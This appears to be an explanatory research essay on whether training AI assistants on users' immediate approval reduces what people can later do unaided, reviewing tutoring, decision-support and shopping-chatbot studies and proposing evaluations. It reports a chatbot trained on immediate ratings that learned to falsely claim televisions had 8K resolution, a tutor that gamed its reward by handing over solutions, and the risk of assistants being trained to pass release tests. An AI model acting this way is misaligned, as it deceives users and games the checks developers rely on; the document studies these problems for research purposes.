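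Users might also learn to give later effects more weight, since the Middlebury students who had used AI and then taken tests without it judged its effect fairly accurately. But someone who always has an assistant may never find out what she can do without it.

### When the answer is what people need

An assistant that gives more answers after training hasn't necessarily become worse. A person who wants a customs form filled in, for example, has good reason to give a low rating to an assistant that asks her what she already knows about tariffs.

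Suppose that later effects matter in a share q of requests, and only the immediate value counts in the rest. If the assistant has to treat everyone alike, answers are worth 8 − 3q on average and hints 6 + 2q, so hints are better only when q is above 0.4. If a quarter of requests come from people who need to learn, answers are worth 7.25 on average and hints 6.5.

The best assistant would give hints to those who needed to learn and answers to everyone else, which would bring the average to 8. Immediate approval is a good guide for three-quarters of these requests but a bad one for the rest. A developer who noticed only that users were happier overall would have no reason to look for the difference.

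### Two assistants from one model

The Turkish trial gave one model two sets of instructions and shows that the way an assistant offers help can affect what students learn. It doesn't show what training on approval would do, because a developer could instruct an assistant trained on approval to give hints, and an assistant without that training could still give answers whenever someone asked.

To isolate the effect of approval training, researchers could train one copy of a model on the ratings people give immediately after getting help, and another on a signal that also reflects what people can do later. They would keep the rest of the training the same. They would then randomly assign new students to practise with one of the two copies or the original model, and test them all later without AI.

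The group using the original model is needed to interpret the result. If students who used the approval-trained copy did worse than those who used the original, approval training would have lowered later performance. If these two groups did equally well but students with the other copy did better, approval training would have done no harm, but the other training would have improved the assistant. Adding a group without AI would show whether using any of the three models was better than practising alone.

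Researchers should also record how often each assistant gave a finished solution. If the approval-trained copy did so more often and its users learned less, the result would fit the argument. If it gave no more finished solutions than the others but its users still learned less, the cause might be something else, such as praise that discouraged them from checking their work.

This experiment would be expensive. Two training runs with the same ratings can produce assistants that behave differently, so researchers would need to train several assistants on each signal. They would also need about 400 students per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the deficit in Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, and more students to allow for differences between assistants trained on the same signal.

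Existing work covers parts of this design. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* tested LearnLM, a model fine-tuned for teaching, with 165 students in five UK schools, but compared it with human tutors, not with a version trained on approval. *TeachLM* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned on real tutoring sessions and asked fewer, more open-ended questions. In its human evaluation, team members pretended to be students, so it can't show whether anyone learned more. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a wider review, found that researchers often evaluate how AI tutors teach, but much less often whether people learn from them, particularly whether the learning lasts or transfers to new problems.

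A developer could start more cheaply by repeating Sharma and colleagues' reward-model experiment with homework questions. For each question, an assistant would generate correct responses ranging from a small hint to a full solution, and the reward model would score them. If the full solution usually scored highest, even when the student had said she was preparing for an exam, the developer would have good reason to pay for the larger experiment.

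## Training assistants for what users can do later

A developer whose reward model favoured full solutions would need another signal to train on. It could give students an unaided test a week after the help and use each score as the reward for that help. Or it could collect such scores once, fit a model that predicts them from conversations, and train on the predictions. It could also leave the training unchanged and use an unaided test to decide whether the finished assistant is fit to release.

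Most attempts to train assistants on later results have used simulated learners, because real test scores arrive slowly and vary a lot between people. A study of exercise advice is an exception.

### Choosing help by its effect on a later test

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used people's later answers without AI as a reward to train a system that chose what kind of help to show. Participants had to decide which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. For each question, the system, which was not a chatbot, could show nothing, an AI recommendation with an explanation, the explanation alone, or a button that revealed both.

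The researchers first collected data from 142 people, choosing the kind of help more or less at random. Each person answered 24 questions in this phase and took short tests without AI before, halfway through and afterwards. Each choice of help then earned the reward

r = (1 − λ)p + λd,

where p is 1 if the person got that question right, and d is 1 if they got a later test question on the same topic right. Setting λ to 0 rewards only immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning. From these rewards, the researchers estimated which kind of help worked best in each of 64 situations. The situations differed in the topic, how well the person had done so far, whether the AI was right, and the person's "need for cognition", or inclination towards effortful thinking.

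They then tried the resulting policies on new people and tested those people without AI at the end of the same session. In the first experiment, with 316 people, the learning policy led to better final scores than the accuracy policy, but only among people low in need for cognition (p = 0.02). Even with the learning policy, this group did no better than people who always got a recommendation and an explanation. In the second experiment, with 964 people, the learning policy did not significantly beat any of the five alternatives.

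The accuracy policy worked much better at its own goal. In both experiments, people were more accurate while receiving help under this policy than when they always got a recommendation. The policy had an unrealistic advantage, though, because the system had information about when the AI was wrong and could hide its advice.

Learning was harder to train for, partly because the signal was weak. Each d came from a single question with two options, so someone who had learned nothing would get it right about half the time. The 142 people gave 852 of these later answers, or about three for each combination of situation and kind of help. Buçinca and colleagues also suspect that none of the four kinds of help reliably taught people much. If so, no way of choosing among them could have either. Trattner cites a later experiment by Buçinca's group in which contrastive explanations, which compare the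 options, led to better unaided performance immediately afterwards than one-sided ones. This method might therefore produce more learning if it had better kinds of help to choose from.

In the second experiment, people high in need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with the learning policy, although their test scores did not differ significantly between the two. A developer who trained an assistant on how much these people felt they had learned would have favoured the accuracy policy.

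### Ratings after a simulated purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, kept ratings as the training signal but collected them after the consequences. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main example is a chatbot that advises shoppers who can't see a product's specifications. Training works as follows:

1. A language model playing a customer asks the chatbot about, say, televisions with 8K resolution, and decides which one to buy, if any.
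2. The simulation reveals whether the chosen television really has 8K resolution.
3. The simulated customer compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on about 10,000 of these choices.

For comparison, they trained another chatbot on choices made without step 2. Its simulated satisfaction ratings rose during training, but the value of customers' purchases fell. It also learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

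The researchers then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned them to one of the two chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. A company that saw only the first row would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot. The experiment did not test anyone's skill, since nobody had to choose a second television without a chatbot.

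A developer could use the same method for tutoring by showing raters a simulated exam result before they judged the help, but would lose the method's main safeguard, which is that the chatbot can't influence the simulated facts. Liang and colleagues could simulate a television's resolution independently of what the chatbot said about it. Because a student's exam result depends on the tutor's messages, the simulation would have to take them into account, and training could then produce messages that raise simulated scores without teaching real students anything.

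### Tutors trained on simulated students

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor on a simulated student's results. Both were small language models. They discussed a mathematics problem for up to 16 turns, and the student model then tried the problem several times. The tutor's reward was

r = (share of attempts correct) − λ × (1 if the judges rejected the conversation, otherwise 0).

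In further checks, AI judges assessed whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful. For each problem, the researchers generated eight conversations and made the tutor more likely to produce messages like those in the conversations with above-average rewards.

| Tutor | Gain in the student's success rate (points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution |
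|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Judges' approval only | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Without a penalty, a tutor rewarded for the student's success after the lesson almost always gave the answer. This earned the reward because the student model then tried the same problem with the conversation still in its context. The reward was therefore closer to measuring assisted performance than what a student can do alone. The penalty mostly stopped the tutor from giving answers, but it depends on AI judges' opinions of good teaching, so the training was again partly based on approval.

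The researchers can't fix this by clearing the conversation and setting a new problem. The student model doesn't change during the lesson, so without the conversation it would perform as if the lesson had never happened. A simulated delayed test needs a model of what students remember and forget. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that learning should be measured with a delayed test and that they haven't validated the method with real students.

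Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used a predictive model instead. For each point in a set of recorded conversations, they gathered possible replies from human tutors and several language models. The predictive model scored how likely the student's next answer was to be right after each reply, and GPT-4o scored how well the reply followed teaching principles. The researchers averaged the two scores and trained a tutor to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies whenever their averages differed by more than 0.1.

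The predictive model assigned a higher probability to a correct student answer than to an incorrect one about 76% of the time. Once the new tutor had been trained, the model predicted that 65% of students' next answers would be right with that tutor, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors. But the same model had supplied the reward, so the result mainly shows that the training worked as intended. A tutor can also make the next answer more likely to be right by asking an easier question. GPT-3.5 played the students in the recorded conversations, and no real students took a test afterwards, which Scarlatos and colleagues call their most significant limitation.

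A developer could train a similar model to predict students' unaided scores a week later, but would need to assign the help at random when collecting the data. Otherwise, the model might learn that students who ask for explanations do well, and then reward tutors for conversations that sound like those of able students.

Simulated students can at least make realistic mistakes. In *StudentSim* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues built simulators from the records of real chess players, language learners and mathematics students. The chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted to imitate the player. *PEARL* (2026) trains Socratic tutors with a simulator that separates a student's thinking from their decisions, and *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) has language models predict what real students said next.

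How students respond to teaching is much harder to reproduce. When given a tutor's advice, the chess simulators switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, which Yang and colleagues count as a success. But a language model wrote the advice and a chess engine chose the move, so there was no record of how the real players would have responded. If the real players would have followed the advice only half the time, a simulator that followed it 91% of the time would be too easy to teach.

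The researchers used a version of this simulator to train a chess tutor, rewarding advice that improved the simulated player's next move. Eight competitive players judged 90.5% of its responses free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before this training and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The reward also included checks for factual mistakes and teaching style, which the GPT-5.4 version lacked, so the better simulator may not explain the difference. Nobody tested whether learners played better alone afterwards.

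A good test of simulated students would be whether they reproduce the results of trials with real students. In a simulation of the Turkish trial, for example, they should do worse on the exam after practising with the chatbot that gives answers than with the one that gives hints. A simulator that produced the opposite result would be a bad guide for training assistants, even if its simulated students made realistic mistakes.

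### What a reliable score costs

To compare two assistants on a later test, researchers need enough people for the difference to stand out from the variation between them. For a difference of d standard deviations, the usual formula for the number in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d².

The 1.96 comes from a 5% two-sided significance test, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, it becomes

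n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

| Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.4 standard deviations | about 100 people |
| 0.2 standard deviations | about 390 people |
| 0.1 standard deviations | about 1,570 people |
| Adenoma detection rates of 28.4% and 22.4% | about 820 colonoscopies |

Halving the difference a study is meant to detect quadruples the number of people needed. Adjusting for a good pretest reduces that number, from 390 to about 200 if pretest scores have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores.

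Because one doctor's results tend to be similar, the number of colonoscopies must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number each doctor does and ρ is the correlation between results from the same doctor. With 40 procedures per doctor and an assumed correlation of 0.02, each group would need about 1,460 colonoscopies by 37 doctors, whereas the Polish study had 19 doctors altogether.

These numbers are manageable for comparing two finished assistants, but training requires judgments about thousands of individual responses. Suppose a developer gives hints to one student and answers to another for a whole practice session, then uses their exam scores to decide which kind of help was better. If hints raise scores by 0.2 standard deviations on average, the student who got hints will score higher only 56% of the time. If a single message raises scores by 0.01 standard deviations, the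 student who got it will score higher about 50.3% of the time. Training can average out this noise, but detecting an effect one-twentieth as large takes 400 times as many comparisons.

Real delayed scores are therefore better for choosing among a few assistants, or a few sets of instructions for one assistant, than for rewarding individual messages. Developers could also use the scores to check a simulator or predictive model.

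### Learning modes and release tests

Anthropic and OpenAI already offer learning modes meant to support students' own work instead of just supplying answers. As of mid-2026, Fan had found no public evaluation of what students learned from any such mode.

The results from the Turkish trial's hint-giving chatbot are encouraging but can't replace such an evaluation, because that chatbot had teachers' notes on each problem and a general-purpose assistant usually won't. Telling a model to teach may also have less effect than a developer hopes. Fan cites a comparison by Borchers and Shou in which language models only marginally reproduced an established tutoring system's ability to adapt to students, and the model that followed instructions best tended to give overly direct feedback.

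A learning mode also can't help students who don't use it. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading because, as Fan notes, students who already have more support are more likely to adopt tools designed for learning. A developer could avoid this problem by prompting a randomly chosen half of students to turn the mode on, then testing everyone. But if the prompt persuaded only an extra 20% of students to use it, a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations for them would average 0.04 across the whole prompted group. Detecting that would take about 9,800 students per group. A company with millions of users could show the prompt to that many, but getting them all to sit a supervised test would be much harder.

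Developers could adapt Trattner's protocol for evaluating AI claim-checking tools into a release test. The protocol randomly assigns people to use one of two versions of the tool, practice without AI, or do an unrelated activity, and later tests everyone on new claims without the tool. In a release test, the two versions could be the new assistant and the current one. Developers would have to decide beforehand whether to allow ordinary web search during the test, since that changes which ability the test measures. Any quizzes before the final test also give people practice, so every group should take the same ones.

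The developer would also need a rule for passing, such as releasing the assistant only if the 95% interval ruled out a deficit of more than 0.1 standard deviations compared with practice without AI. If practice with the assistant and practice without AI were equally effective, the developer would need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of passing.

Once a test decides whether a product ships, developers have a reason to train for it. An assistant could raise scores on a fractions test by drilling users on the likely questions, much as some calculus instructors may have taught to the exam. To make this harder, an outside group could write new questions for each release, keep them secret and include unfamiliar kinds of problem. The test should also measure immediate usefulness, because some users only want a task done. In the exercise study, a policy trained for both accuracy and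 learning (λ = 0.5) did not do significantly worse on either than the policies trained for only one, though learning hardly differed between any of the policies.

### Taking help away

Researchers have to watch doctors work without an AI to find out whether using it has made them less skilled. If the AI helps find adenomas, some patients will lose that benefit during the test. Withholding the AI is easier to justify when its benefit is uncertain, or when a hospital is installing it in stages and some patients would have gone without it anyway.

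Researchers could also have the doctor inspect the bowel first without the AI and then with it, in the same procedure. The patient would still get the AI's help, but the examination would take longer, and a doctor who knows a second look is coming might search less carefully the first time. Testing doctors on recorded videos avoids any risk to patients, but it shows only whether they recognise a growth, not whether they point the camera at it.

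Taking a chatbot away from students for a 20-minute quiz does them little harm, and schools already set supervised exams. Giving some students an assistant that researchers suspect will teach them less is harder to justify. In the Turkish trial, exam scores counted towards students' grades, so students randomly assigned the answer-giving chatbot may have received lower exam marks because of it, although their practice marks rose. Researchers could limit this harm by keeping test scores out of grades and reteaching the topic afterwards.

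Linking students' conversations to their test results also creates a record that schools could use against them. Fan recommends keeping the data away from the teachers who give grades, deleting it after a set time, and letting students opt out without an academic penalty. But if the students who rely most on finished answers opt out, the developer will learn little about them.
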